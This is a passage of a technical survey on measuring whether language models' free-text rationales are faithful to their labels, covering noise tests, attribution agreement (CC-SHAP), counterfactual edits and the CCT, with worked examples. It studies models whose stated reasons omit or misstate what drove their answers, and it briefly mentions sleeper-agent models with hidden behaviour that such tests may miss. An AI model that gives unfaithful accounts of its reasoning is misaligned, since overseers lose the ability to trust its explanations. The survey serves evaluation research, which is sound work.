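The match depends partly on how the rationales are scored. An earlier version of the paper scored them by how accurately a model could predict the label from the rationale alone. By that measure, the e-SNLI rationales got worse between variances of 15 and 30, and so did the labels. But on CoS-E 1.0, the rationales began to get worse at a variance of 5 and the labels only at 10.

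### What the model writes under noise

Without noise, the model answers the hamburger question with "have fun" and explains that "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do". The paper also shows the model's outputs for three other CoS-E 1.0 questions across the noise levels. One asks where a man who wants to watch the game would install air conditioning (the correct answer is "house"). Another asks what a computer might cause for someone who uses it to talk to their granddaughter ("happiness"), and the third asks what to do when communicating with a boss ("transfer of information").

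| Variance | Air conditioning | Granddaughter | Boss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "house", the only place that would have it | "stress", because a computer is used to communicate with a granddaughter | "transfer of information", the only appropriate option |
| 15 | Same, except for one word | "stress", because a computer is used to talk to people | Same, except for one word |
| 20 | "movie theatre", the only option that is not a movie | Fragments about using a computer to talk | "transfer of information" repeated, with no marked rationale |
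| 25 | Mostly the word "explain" | "answer" repeated | "transfer of information" repeated |
| 30 | "house of" repeated | "answer" repeated | Claims that "argument" is the answer |

At a variance of 20, the output for the boss question still begins with the correct answer, but it lacks the word "explanation:", which separates the label from the rationale. Wiegreffe and colleagues count every such output as a wrong label because they can't tell where the label ends. This is why accuracy falls to zero at high noise, when random guessing would score about a third. Part of the drop in the label curve therefore comes from lost formatting, which damages the rationale at the same time.

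For the granddaughter question, the label and rationale are both fairly stable up to a noise level of 15, which counts as evidence that they are connected. But talking to a granddaughter is no reason for "stress", and the rationale would fit "happiness" better. So a label and rationale can both stay stable under noise even if they have little to do with each other.

The air conditioning question looks more like real association, since the label switches to "movie theatre" and the rationale changes to match. However, the rationale uses the same "is the only" pattern as the hamburger rationale. The model writes the label before the rationale, so it could copy the label into this pattern without using anything that led to the label.

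### Why rationale quality rises after its minimum

Rationale quality rises again above a noise variance of 20, although the text keeps getting worse. This is probably because the simulator also has the original question. A readable rationale for "movie theatre" can lead the simulator away from the correct answer, which makes rationale quality negative. "House of house of house" doesn't support any answer, so the simulator can rely on the question instead. If it ignored the broken text completely, rationale quality would be zero.

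A score of zero would be better than the model's usual score on CoS-E, which is negative even without noise, so gibberish could score better than the model's normal rationales. The rise is therefore not a sign of recovery, and only the part of the curve before the minimum can show whether the rationales fail along with the labels.

### The missing control

At high noise, the encoder passes on very little about the question, so every output that depends on the question should fail. If one decoder named a sentence's topic and another counted its verbs, enough noise would ruin both outputs if the decoders shared an encoder, even though the tasks are unrelated. Even two models with separate encoders might fail at similar noise levels if both started from the same pretrained T5. The common drop near 15 to 20 may mostly reflect how much noise T5 tolerates.

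Wiegreffe and colleagues do not report a noise test on separately trained models, so their curves have no baseline. Their other experiments already include two suitable models, a T5 that outputs only labels and another that outputs only rationales. Adding the same noise to both would show how closely the curves match when the two outputs share no computation.

The joint model can copy its label, so a second control is also necessary, where the separate rationale model would receive the label model's prediction as text.

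| System | What could make the outputs fail together |
|---|---|
| Separate models, no label passed on | The same input and noise |
| Separate models, label passed on as text | The above, plus the written label |
| Joint model | The above, plus shared computation |

If the joint model's outputs fail together no more often than those of the second system, the test provides no evidence of shared computation.

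Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) raise a related objection in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*. They point out that changing the label an explainer receives may be enough to change its explanation, in which case the noise test would give a high score whether or not the original explanation was faithful.

Their experiments include a system much like the second control. A classifier labels pairs of images and sentences, and a separately trained GPT-2 explains the label. The researchers tested several metrics by withholding parts of the explainer's input. One metric is a label-rationale association score, which they describe as a test of whether label and explanation are similarly robust to noise.

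| What the explainer receives | Association score |
|---|---|
| Image, sentence and label | 0.788 |
| Label only | 0.630 |
| Sentence only | 0.561 |
| Image only | 0.298 |

The score favors the explainer with the full input, as Sia and colleagues acknowledge. But the explainer that receives only the label comes second, even though it has no access to the image or sentence it is supposed to discuss. If it always writes the same text for the same label, its explanation changes exactly when the label does, which the noise test would count as perfect association. These figures don't provide the missing baseline for T5, because the models and the task are different.

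### Counting agreements example by example

The curves have another weakness, which is that they show how many labels and rationales survive but not whether they belong to the same examples. Suppose that at some noise level 60 of 100 labels are stable, and so are 60 of 100 rationales. The two curves meet at this point, but the underlying counts could be very different:

| | Both stable | Both unstable | Only one stable | Agreements |
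|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least possible agreement | 20 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Independent | 36 | 16 | 48 | 52 |
| Complete agreement | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 |

Independence already predicts 52 agreements, because 0.6 × 0.6 gives 36 cases in which both are stable and 0.4 × 0.4 gives 16 in which neither is. Only the excess over 52 is evidence of association. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, expresses this excess as a share of the largest possible one:

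κ = (A − E) / (1 − E), with E = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

A is the observed rate of agreement, E is the rate expected if labels and rationales were independent, and p and q are the shares of labels and rationales that are stable. With 76 agreements, κ would be (0.76 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.5.

Low noise also reveals very little, because when 98% of labels and 98% of rationales are stable, they would agree in 96% of cases even if they were independent. On CoS-E, most of the useful evidence would have to come from the narrow range of noise levels where many outputs change but the text is still readable.

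Broken text can inflate the count even within that range. Suppose 30 of the 100 outputs are gibberish, so that label and rationale are both unstable in all 30. If the two are independent among the 70 readable outputs, they still agree in about 53 of those, for a total of 83. The gibberish accounts for all of the apparently strong association (κ = 0.65). Outputs without a recognizable label and rationale therefore need a separate count.

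Differences in question difficulty have a similar effect. In another made-up case, the label and rationale are each stable 90% of the time on the easy half of the questions and 30% of the time on the hard half, and they are independent within each half. They agree 82% of the time on easy questions and 58% on hard ones, which averages 70%. Each is still stable 60% of the time overall, so if they were independent across all questions, they would agree only 52% of the time.

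A better test would add new noise to each question many times and check whether the label and rationale change on the same attempts. Some attempts would still do more damage than others and affect both outputs for that reason alone. Running the separate models on the same noise would show how much agreement this produces.

The researchers would also need to decide how to judge whether a single rationale is stable. They could give a simulator the original question and check whether the noisy rationale leads it to the same answer as the noise-free one. This would allow for paraphrases, but the simulator's mistakes would add errors.

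### Later uses

Chen and colleagues repeated the noise procedure with T5 Large on ECQA, mainly to see how well different metrics respond to noise. They tested one model that writes the label first and another that writes the rationale first. In the rationale-first model, REV and rationale quality followed similar trends. In the label-first model, REV did not drop until the noise variance exceeded about 20, while rationale quality followed a quite different trend.

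The reason appears to be that the noisy label-first model sometimes chose a wrong label and then wrote a reasonable-sounding rationale for it. REV can give such a rationale a high score for supporting the model's own label, whereas rationale quality penalizes it. If label accuracy falls while REV stays steady, the original four-way scheme would classify the label as unstable and the rationale as stable, and count this as evidence against association. But a rationale that changes to support the new label is closely connected to that label. The test needs to measure whether the rationale still matches the label beside it, which neither average quality nor unchanged wording captures.

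*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2023) describes passing the noise test as a necessary condition for faithful explanations. Instead of repeating the test, it uses three other metrics to study models that explain answers to questions about images. Its experiments include a control that would suit the noise test, a baseline explainer that receives the question and the answer but none of the answering model's internal features.

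Random noise may also be a lenient test, because it damages everything at once. A deliberate attack can search for changes that affect only one output. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) attacked models that highlight input words as their rationales. The attacks shifted the highlights even when the predictions stayed the same. Training on human highlights did not prevent this, and using adversarial training to make the predictions more robust did not significantly help. These results may not carry over to free-text rationales, but they suggest that a label and rationale that fail together under random noise might still fail separately under a targeted attack.

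Wiegreffe and colleagues suggested extending their test to edits of individual input words. Neither that version nor one using paraphrases appears to have been published for free-text rationales, and the test doesn't seem to have been applied to large language models. Paraphrasing would suit those models well because it doesn't require access to embeddings. The model would also still receive ordinary sentences, so its output should remain readable enough to compare label and rationale case by case.

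## Comparing which input words drive the label and which drive the rationale

Random noise damages every input word at once, so it can't show which words each output depends on. Attribution methods try to show this by scoring each input token's influence on a particular output. Suppose the label "contradiction" depends almost entirely on "sleeping", while the rationale "A man cannot knead dough while he sleeps" depends just as much on "kneading" and "dough". The two outputs then depend on the input differently, and the label may come from a shortcut that the rationale leaves out.

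Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether the same input tokens are important for both the label and the rationale, a property they call feature importance agreement. They used the self-rationalizing T5 from their noise experiment.

### Attribution by gradients

T5 chooses each output token by computing a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The gradient of the chosen token's logit with respect to an input embedding shows how the logit would respond to a tiny change in that embedding. The gradient has one component for each dimension of the embedding, and the L1 norm reduces these to a single number by adding their absolute values:

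a(x_i; l) = Σ_d | ∂l / ∂x_{i,d} |

Here x_i is the embedding of input token i, d runs over its dimensions, and l is the logit. If a gradient has the components 0.2, −0.3 and 0.1, its L1 norm is 0.6. Adding the components without taking absolute values gives 0, as if the token had no influence. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the norm identified important tokens better than the plain sum did. But the norm discards the sign, so it doesn't distinguish a word that supports an output from one that counts against it.

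An output usually has several tokens, so the next step is to add up the scores over all of them. The sum splits into a label part and a rationale part:

a(x_i) = Σ_{k ∈ L} a(x_i; l_k) + Σ_{k ∈ R} a(x_i; l_k)

L contains the positions of the label tokens, and R contains the positions of the rationale tokens. Each part gives its own ranking of the input tokens. For the hamburger question, the label part is concentrated on the answer option "have fun", while the rationale part is spread more evenly, with peaks on words such as "trying".

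### Masking important tokens and retraining

A gradient describes only tiny changes, so a token with a high score might still be unimportant. Wiegreffe and colleagues checked their scores with Remove and Retrain (Hooker et al., 2019). They replaced the top-scoring 10% of tokens in every example with the mask tokens that T5 uses in pretraining, then trained a new model on the masked training set and tested it on the masked test set. They repeated this for 20% and 30% of tokens, and again with randomly chosen tokens.

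Retraining is necessary because a model fine-tuned only on complete inputs might fail on masked ones just because they differ from its fine-tuning data. If the retrained model does worse than one trained with random masking, the masked tokens must have contained information that the remaining tokens can't fully replace.

The same procedure serves as both a reliability check on the attributions and a test of agreement:

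| Masked tokens | Measured output | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Important for the label | Label accuracy | Reliability check |
| Important for the rationale | Rationale quality | Reliability check |
| Important for the rationale | Label accuracy | Test of agreement |
| Important for the label | Rationale quality | Test of agreement |

The attributions passed the reliability checks. In the agreement test on CoS-E 1.0, masking the input tokens important to the rationale lowered label accuracy more than random masking did, but less than masking the tokens important to the label. Masking the tokens important to the label also damaged rationales more than random masking did. Wiegreffe and colleagues report similar results for e-SNLI and CoS-E 1.11, and conclude that label and rationale are associated on all three datasets.

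The standard for passing was lenient. A result had to be "notably different from random" in only one direction, and Wiegreffe and colleagues did not define how large the difference had to be. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, criticize the loose thresholds and say the design choices were neither well motivated nor tested against alternatives. The criticism of the design choices is only partly fair, because Wiegreffe and colleagues did compare several ways of computing the attributions.

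On CoS-E 1.0, plain gradients and gradients multiplied by the embeddings did about equally well in the reliability check, but they shared only 17% of their top 10% of tokens, 24% of their top 20% and 31% of their top 30%. If these are shares of each selection, two random selections would overlap by 10%, 20% and 30%. Two methods can therefore do equally well in the check while selecting nearly unrelated sets of tokens, which leaves it unclear which tokens the original model used.

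### The turning point in rationale quality

As in the noise test, the rationale quality score falls at first, then rises once the rationales are too garbled to mislead the simulator, so after the turning point a higher score means worse rationales.

Wiegreffe and colleagues use two criteria. Masking important tokens should give a lower score than random masking before either curve has turned, and a higher score after both have turned. Neither criterion applies when only one curve has turned.

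Suppose random masking gives scores of −8, −10 and −12 at masking levels of 10%, 20% and 30%, while masking important tokens gives −12, −9 and −6. At 10%, masking important tokens seems to do more damage. At 20% and 30%, the rationales produced by masking important tokens might be so bad that the simulator ignores them, or they might be better than those produced by random masking, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. With only three masking levels, we have to use the same few points to judge both where the curves turn and which kind of masking does more harm.

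### What agreement can come from

The joint T5 writes its label first, so the rationale can depend on the input through the label alone. Suppose there are two labels, A and B, and the model has a stock rationale for each. The probability of a rationale r is then

p(r | x) = p(A | x) · p(r | A) + p(B | x) · p(r | B)

Since p(B | x) = 1 − p(A | x), its gradient with respect to the input is

∇p(r | x) = [ p(r | A) − p(r | B) ] · ∇p(A | x)

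The bracketed term is the same for every input word, so the words rank in the same order for the label and the rationale. Agreement would be perfect even though the model wrote the rationale from the label alone.

The gradient scores avoid this problem. When T5 writes the rationale, the label is already fixed text, and a gradient can't pass through the choice of a word. But masking words and retraining the model brings the problem back. If hiding "sleeping" makes the new model answer "neutral", its rationale will probably support "neutral", and rationale quality will fall because the simulator's target is the correct label. Masking the label's important words should therefore damage the rationales of any model whose rationales follow its labels.

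Masking the rationale's important words and measuring label accuracy is more informative, because the label can't depend on text that comes after it. But a drop in accuracy may only show that both outputs are about the same sentence. In the swing example, hiding "mother" removes a word anyone would need to label the pair and to explain the label. Two separate networks, one for labels and one for rationales, could therefore show the same agreement. Wiegreffe and colleagues don't report this baseline for either this test or the noise test.

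The test can also miss a model's reliance on a word. If two words contain the same information, a retrained model can use whichever one remains, so masking the word that the original model relied on may reduce performance only slightly.

### Shapley values and CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank compare the two sets of attributions directly, without retraining. Their measure, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. Here the players are the input tokens, and the payout is the probability that the model gives to an output token. Token j receives

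φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ val(S ∪ {j}) − val(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other n − 1 tokens, and val(S) is the output's probability when the model receives only the tokens in S. The first bracket is a weight that treats every order of adding the tokens equally, and the second is the change in probability from adding token j to S. The values of all the tokens add up to the probability with the full input minus the probability with no input. A token that never changes the probability has a value of zero.

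The number of subsets doubles with each extra token, so an input of 20 tokens has more than a million. Parcalabescu and Frank approximate the values from a random sample of 2n + 1 subsets, or 41 for this input.

They then convert the values to ratios and average the ratios over the T tokens of an output:

r_j^t = φ_j^t / Σ_i |φ_i^t|

c_j = (1/T) · Σ_t r_j^t

This gives one list of contributions for the answer, C(P), and another for the explanation, C(E). CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

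CC-SHAP = Σ_j c_j(P) · c_j(E) / ( ‖C(P)‖ · ‖C(E)‖ )

It ranges from −1 to 1, and reaches 1 when both outputs draw on the input in the same proportions.

This made-up example uses four words from the pair about the man kneading dough. The probability of "contradiction" is 0.40 without these words and 0.90 with all four, so their Shapley values add up to 0.50. The rationale has only two words, "knead" and "sleeps", to keep the arithmetic short.

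| | man | kneading | dough | sleeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value for the label | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Ratio for the label | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| Ratio for "knead" | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Ratio for "sleeps" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Average for the rationale | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Multiplying the label's ratios by the rationale's averages and adding the results gives 0.366. Treated as vectors, the two lists have lengths 0.809 and 0.548, so CC-SHAP is 0.366 / (0.809 × 0.548) = 0.83. The score is high even though the label rests mostly on one word and the rationale presents a comparison. If the rationale had used the four words in the proportions 0.15, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.05, the score would have been 0.23.

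Unlike the L1 norm, Shapley values can be negative, so a word's contributions can cancel out when averaged across rationale tokens. If a word makes one token more likely and another less likely by the same ratio, it looks irrelevant.

When an explanation is written after the answer, the prompt already contains the answer, and the ratios cover only the words of the original question. The score therefore excludes influence that passes through the label. But if the answer determines nearly the whole explanation, converting to ratios magnifies the question's small contributions, which may be mostly noise. Parcalabescu and Frank added a check for explanation tokens to which the input contributes almost nothing, and they describe such tokens as very rare.

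### Scores and agreement with other tests

Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 open models on 100 examples from each of five tasks. The tasks are e-SNLI, ComVE (deciding which of two sentences defies common sense), and three from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. The models either explained their answers afterwards or reasoned step by step before answering. The table gives CC-SHAP averaged over the five tasks. The chat versions have extra training to follow instructions.

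| Model | Explanation after, base | Explanation after, chat | Reasoning before, base | Reasoning before, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.09 | 0.06 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.10 | 0.14 | −0.08 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.14 | 0.14 | −0.12 | 0.11 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Chat versions of Llama and Mistral scored higher than the base versions, while Falcon showed no clear pattern. Model size made no consistent difference. The eleventh model, the much weaker GPT-2, had the highest single-task score, 0.35, for its step-by-step reasoning on ComVE. It got 49% of the answers right there, about the same as guessing.

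All the averages are close to zero. This could mean that the models use the input in unrelated ways when they answer and when they explain, but sampling error in the Shapley values would also lower the scores. Averages barely changed when Parcalabescu and Frank repeated the ComVE experiment three times with seven of the models, but an average over 100 examples can be stable even if the individual estimates are poor. One could check this by estimating the contributions to the same answer twice, with different random subsets. If those two estimates had a similarity of only 0.3, a CC-SHAP of 0.2 would be fairly high.

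Parcalabescu and Frank also ran seven existing tests on the same models and data. Some insert words or misleading suggestions into the question, and others corrupt the reasoning. Results differed widely between tests. For Llama 2 7B on e-SNLI, between 1% and 65% of explanations passed, depending on the test. GPT-2 often passed or failed a test on every example because the changes didn't affect its output.

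CC-SHAP agreed most often with counterfactual edits, which check whether an explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer, but the correlation between the two averaged only 0.07 over 55 combinations of model and task. It ranged from −0.23 to 0.42, and was at least 0.1 in 23 combinations and at most −0.1 in 5. With 100 examples per combination, two unrelated tests would reach 0.1 or higher in about 9 combinations by chance, and −0.1 or lower in about 9 others, so the two do seem to be related, but very weakly.

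### Newer models and other attribution methods

CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example, which makes large studies slow. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, used two faster attribution methods to study more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. One, LIME, masks random parts of the input and fits a simple linear model to the effects. The other, Layer Integrated Gradients (LIG), adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

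They compared the attributions by cosine similarity and by Spearman's rank correlation, which considers only the order of the tokens' scores. These are the average scores for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Dataset | LIME, cosine | LIME, rank | LIG, cosine | LIG, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.45 |

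On the ARC datasets of multiple-choice science questions, agreement is much higher with LIG than with LIME when measured by rank, but lower when measured by cosine similarity. These scores therefore can't support a general statement about how well the model's answers and explanations agree. They were also almost the same for correct and incorrect answers.

Admoni and colleagues prefer rank correlation because it separates explanations of the same answer more widely. On ECQA with LIME, the worst of five explanations averaged 0.05 and the best 0.32. But a noisy score would also produce a wide spread. Rank correlation can also fail to detect a shortcut. In the four-word example, the words rank in the same order for the label and the rationale, so the correlation is 1, even though "sleeping" has twice the share in the label that it has in the rationale.

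LIME and LIG also ranked the explanations differently. Across 10,880 ECQA questions, their top explanation out of five matched about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five explanations would agree just as much, though Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement.

Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to prefer explanations with high rank correlations over those with low ones. For Llama-3.1-8B on ECQA with LIME, the average correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.21. Training only on the best explanations, without bad ones for contrast, lowered it to 0.11. The gains mostly did not transfer from one attribution method to another. They argue that the models weren't just exploiting noise in one method, because cosine similarity also improved without being a training target. This is weak evidence, since both scores are computed from the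 same attributions and any errors in those attributions affect both.

CC-SHAP is still used. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) adapts it to classifying emails, and *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) includes it in a study of models compressed by storing their weights at lower precision. It is harder to apply to the strongest commercial models because it needs many runs and access to output token probabilities, which providers often withhold.

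### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of the tests they compared, including their own CC-SHAP, measures faithfulness. A faithful explanation has to match the process inside the model, but most of the tests only compare outputs, and CC-SHAP adds only the effects of inputs on outputs. They say the tests measure self-consistency instead. A model could be self-consistent even if separate parameters produced its answers and explanations, or if it were a "sleeper agent" with hidden behavior that appears only under certain conditions. A pass is therefore always provisional, because another edit might expose an inconsistency. Nobody has true faithfulness scores to check the tests against, and Parcalabescu and Frank take the disagreement between tests as further evidence for their view.

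The argument is convincing about explanations that pass the tests but weaker about those that fail. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness. If removing a word changes the answer but the explanation states that the word made no difference, the explanation is wrong about a cause of the answer, and an experimenter can establish this without looking at the weights. The tests may disagree because some measure faithfulness badly or because they capture different kinds of unfaithfulness, so their disagreement doesn't show that none of them measures faithfulness.

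Agreement between attributions may not be necessary for faithfulness. A model might truthfully explain that the color of the swing did not affect its label. It has to use the word "yellow" to write this, though the word contributed nothing to the label, so the truthful explanation gets a lower CC-SHAP score. The score also doesn't depend on what the explanation claims, so a false account of how the right words led to the label could score very well.

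*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) addresses the complaint that tests ignore a model's internals. It uses activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal activity to see how the output changes, to compare what causes the answer with what causes the explanation. Among models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, those with alignment training tended to give more faithful explanations by this measure. Similarly, the Llama and Mistral chat models had higher CC-SHAP scores.

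Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, address the lack of true scores by changing what a model believes. They might edit one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. An explanation that calls her a researcher is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A good metric should give the faithful explanation the higher score, and random scores would do so half the time. These are the results for CC-SHAP with explanations after the answer:

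| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Checking facts | 0.554 | 0.540 |
| Counting objects | 0.551 | 0.466 |
| Questions that need several facts | 0.475 | 0.560 |
| Completing analogies | 0.345 | 0.898 |

Most of these scores are close to chance. The analogy scores are unreliable because the edits often failed on that task. CC-SHAP beat simulatability and counterfactual edits, neither of which scored above 0.08. But those two tests give coarse results that often tie, and a tie counts as a failure. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced pass-or-fail results with continuous scores in a different test, that test's score on fact-checking rose from 0.008 to 0.824.

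The benchmark is also a poor match for what CC-SHAP measures. The "researcher" and "lawyer" explanations cite different facts, but the question is the same. A model could weight the question's words identically in both cases, which would leave CC-SHAP little basis for distinguishing the faithful explanation from the unfaithful one.

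## Editing the input and checking whether the rationale reports the change

Attribution methods estimate how much each input word influences the label and the rationale, but they don't account for the claims in the rationale. Editing the input is a simpler check. An experimenter adds a word, sees whether the label changes, and reads the new rationale to see whether it mentions the word. If the word changed the label but isn't mentioned, the rationale has omitted one of the label's causes.

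Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) called this the counterfactual test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model's label is "neutral" and its rationale is "Not all men are tall." When the hypothesis becomes "A tall person in a blue suit", the label changes to "contradiction", which makes sense because the suit in the premise is black. But the new rationale, "A man is not a tall person", does not mention color.

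The test counts a rationale as unfaithful if

ŷ(x′) ≠ ŷ(x) and W ∩ r(x′) = ∅

Here x′ is the input with the words W inserted, and r(x′) is the new rationale. The second condition means that none of the inserted words appear in r(x′). A paraphrase ought to count as a mention, but the automatic check looks only for the exact words. One of the researchers read 800 test cases and found no paraphrases.

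### Random and trained edits

Atanasova and colleagues used a random editor and a trained editor to find words to insert. The random editor puts an adjective before a noun or an adverb before a verb, trying four words at each of four positions. The trained editor is a T5 that learned to fill gaps of one to three tokens in an input, given the label the explained model predicted. At test time it receives a different label, so it proposes words that would suit that label.

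The tests covered the four T5 systems from Hase and colleagues, which combine joint or separate training with reasoning or rationalizing. The datasets were e-SNLI, CoS-E and ComVE. In ComVE, the task is to spot the nonsensical sentence in a pair. The table gives the range across the four systems, in percent. "Omitted" is the share of label changes where the new rationale leaves out the inserted words.

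| Dataset | Random editor: label changed | Random editor: omitted | Trained editor: label changed | Trained editor: omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 35–39 | 54–60 | 50–60 | 41–53 |
| CoS-E | 39–52 | 76–84 | 50–54 | 75–86 |
| ComVE | 34–42 | 74–83 | 47–51 | 67–80 |

The trained editor changed more labels than the random editor in all 12 cases. Rationales omitted the random editor's words more often than the trained editor's in 10 of the 12. Atanasova and colleagues suggest this may be because the random editor's words are rare in the datasets.

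The high rates on CoS-E may be partly due to the stock phrases these models use. For example, inserting "increasingly" into a question about spending money without paying someone back changes the answer from "debt" to "bankruptcy". The new rationale, "bankruptcy is the only option that is a result of spending money", follows a pattern that leaves little room for an adverb.

These figures don't estimate how many rationales are unfaithful overall, because the editors search for failures and one unreported change is enough to count an example. More attempts would probably raise the figures.

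An omission also doesn't prove the rationale is false. The new word might shift the model's attention to another part of the input, which the rationale then reports correctly. Atanasova and colleagues expect such cases to be rare but did not test this. They acknowledge that a rationale can describe some real reasons without listing all of them.

### Joint and separate training again

The table below shows omission rates for both editors' edits combined. The first number in each cell is a percentage of the examples whose label changed, and the second is a percentage of all test examples.

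| System | e-SNLI | CoS-E | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, reasoning | 53.3 / 34.6 | 85.3 / 51.1 | 78.9 / 48.2 |
| Separate, reasoning | 58.3 / 35.6 | 87.5 / 59.0 | 77.4 / 48.7 |
| Joint, rationalizing | 48.6 / 31.1 | 85.6 / 48.6 | 73.8 / 42.9 |
| Separate, rationalizing | 55.0 / 37.0 | 81.8 / 52.0 | 84.0 / 51.9 |

Omissions make up a larger share of all test examples with separate training in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 9 points. But this share also depends on how easily the edits change each system's label. Among examples whose label changed, omissions are more common with separate training in only four of the six comparisons. Atanasova and colleagues conclude that no arrangement is consistently more faithful. That seems right, particularly because LAS scores for the same four designs varied a lot between training runs.

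The test may also be unfair to the separate systems, whose label model reads the rationale. Suppose an inserted word leads the explainer to write a different rationale, and that rationale changes the label. The label then depends on the rationale, but the test counts the rationale as unfaithful if it doesn't contain the inserted word.

### Rebuilding the input from the rationale

In their second test, Atanasova and colleagues build a new input from the reasons in a model's rationale and check whether the model still gives the same label. This shows whether those reasons are sufficient for the model to reach that label.

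For e-SNLI, the researchers built new inputs using the fixed patterns that most explanations follow. In one example, the premise describes people talking outside a building, and the hypothesis says they are chatting before going in to work. The model answers "neutral" because "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers therefore made "People are talking" the new premise and "They are having a chat" the new hypothesis. The model now answers "entailment" and calls one sentence a rephrasing of the other. Its stated reason evidently was not enough to produce "neutral", though the detail about work might have been.

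For ComVE, the rationale replaces the sensible sentence of the pair. A model that calls "Monkeys have long necks" nonsensical because "Monkeys have short necks" should still do so when choosing between those two sentences. Instead, the model chose "Monkeys have short necks" as the nonsensical sentence, contradicting its own rationale.

On ComVE, the labels changed for 36.9% and 40.3% of examples with the two joint systems, and for 22.7% and 28.5% with the separate ones. Separate training looks better on this test, but the counterfactual test on the same dataset weakly favors joint training. On e-SNLI, the reconstruction test flagged between 7.7% and 9.7% of rationales as unfaithful. These percentages include all test examples, though the researchers could rebuild only 39% to 45% of the inputs. Among the rebuilt inputs, the rates are 17% to 24%.

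The test has a narrow range because the rules for rebuilding inputs are specific to each dataset, and the researchers couldn't devise any for CoS-E. A rebuilt pair also has much less detail than the original, so a changed label might reflect the model's difficulty with unusual inputs. Finally, a rationale can be faithful without being sufficient to produce the label.

### Correlating mentions with the size of the effect

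A model can easily pass the counterfactual test by copying its whole input into its rationale. Suppose the premise is "Three people are riding a carriage pulled by four horses", the hypothesis is "The horses are scrawny", and the experimenter inserts "joyous" before "horses". A rationale that repeats both sentences will mention "joyous", as it would any other inserted word, without showing which words affected the label.

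Another weakness is that the test measures only whether the top label changes. With two labels, an edit that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51% counts as important, but one that raises it from 1% to 49% doesn't.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, designed the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) to fix both problems. They measure the effect of an edit by the total variation distance between the label probabilities before and after it:

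TVD(P, Q) = ½ · Σ_y | P(y) − Q(y) |

Inserting "joyous" lowers the probability of "neutral" from 75.0% to 4.9% and raises "contradiction" from 23.6% to 94.4%, for a TVD of 0.70. CCT is the correlation between TVD and whether the rationale mentions the inserted word. Because a mention is a yes-or-no variable, the correlation reduces to

CCT = [ (mean TVD if mentioned − mean TVD if not) / s ] · √(n_M · n_N) / n

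where s is the standard deviation of TVD over all n edits, n_M is the number with a mention and n_N the number without.

Nine of the examples that Siegel and colleagues print for Llama 2 70B on e-SNLI are enough to show the calculation:

| Inserted word | TVD | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| takeout | 0.92 | yes |
| joyous | 0.70 | yes |
| gloriously | 0.21 | yes |
| badly | 0.02 | yes |
| corrupt | 0.07 | no |
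| prominent | 0.02 | no |
| shaky | 0.02 | no |
| deliriously | 0.01 | no |
| wholesome | 0.00 | no |

The average TVD is 0.463 for words the rationale mentions and 0.024 for words it doesn't, and the standard deviation is 0.326. CCT is therefore (0.439 / 0.326) × √20 / 9 = 0.67. Only "takeout" and "joyous" changed the top label, and the rationales mention both, so they would pass the original test. CCT is below 1 partly because the model also mentions "badly", which had almost no effect. If a model always copied the whole input into its rationale, every word would be mentioned and CCT would be undefined. If it copied words at random, the expected CCT would be zero.

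Siegel and colleagues applied both tests to Llama 2 models that imitated 20 human-written examples in the prompt. These results are for rationales written after the label:

| Model | e-SNLI omitted | e-SNLI CCT | ECQA omitted | ECQA CCT | ComVE omitted | ComVE CCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.5% | 0.245 | 30.4% | 0.047 | 81.3% | 0.040 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39.4% | 0.227 | 28.6% | 0.055 | 82.0% | 0.036 |
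| Llama 2 70B | 29.3% | 0.411 | 24.1% | 0.083 | 70.0% | 0.172 |

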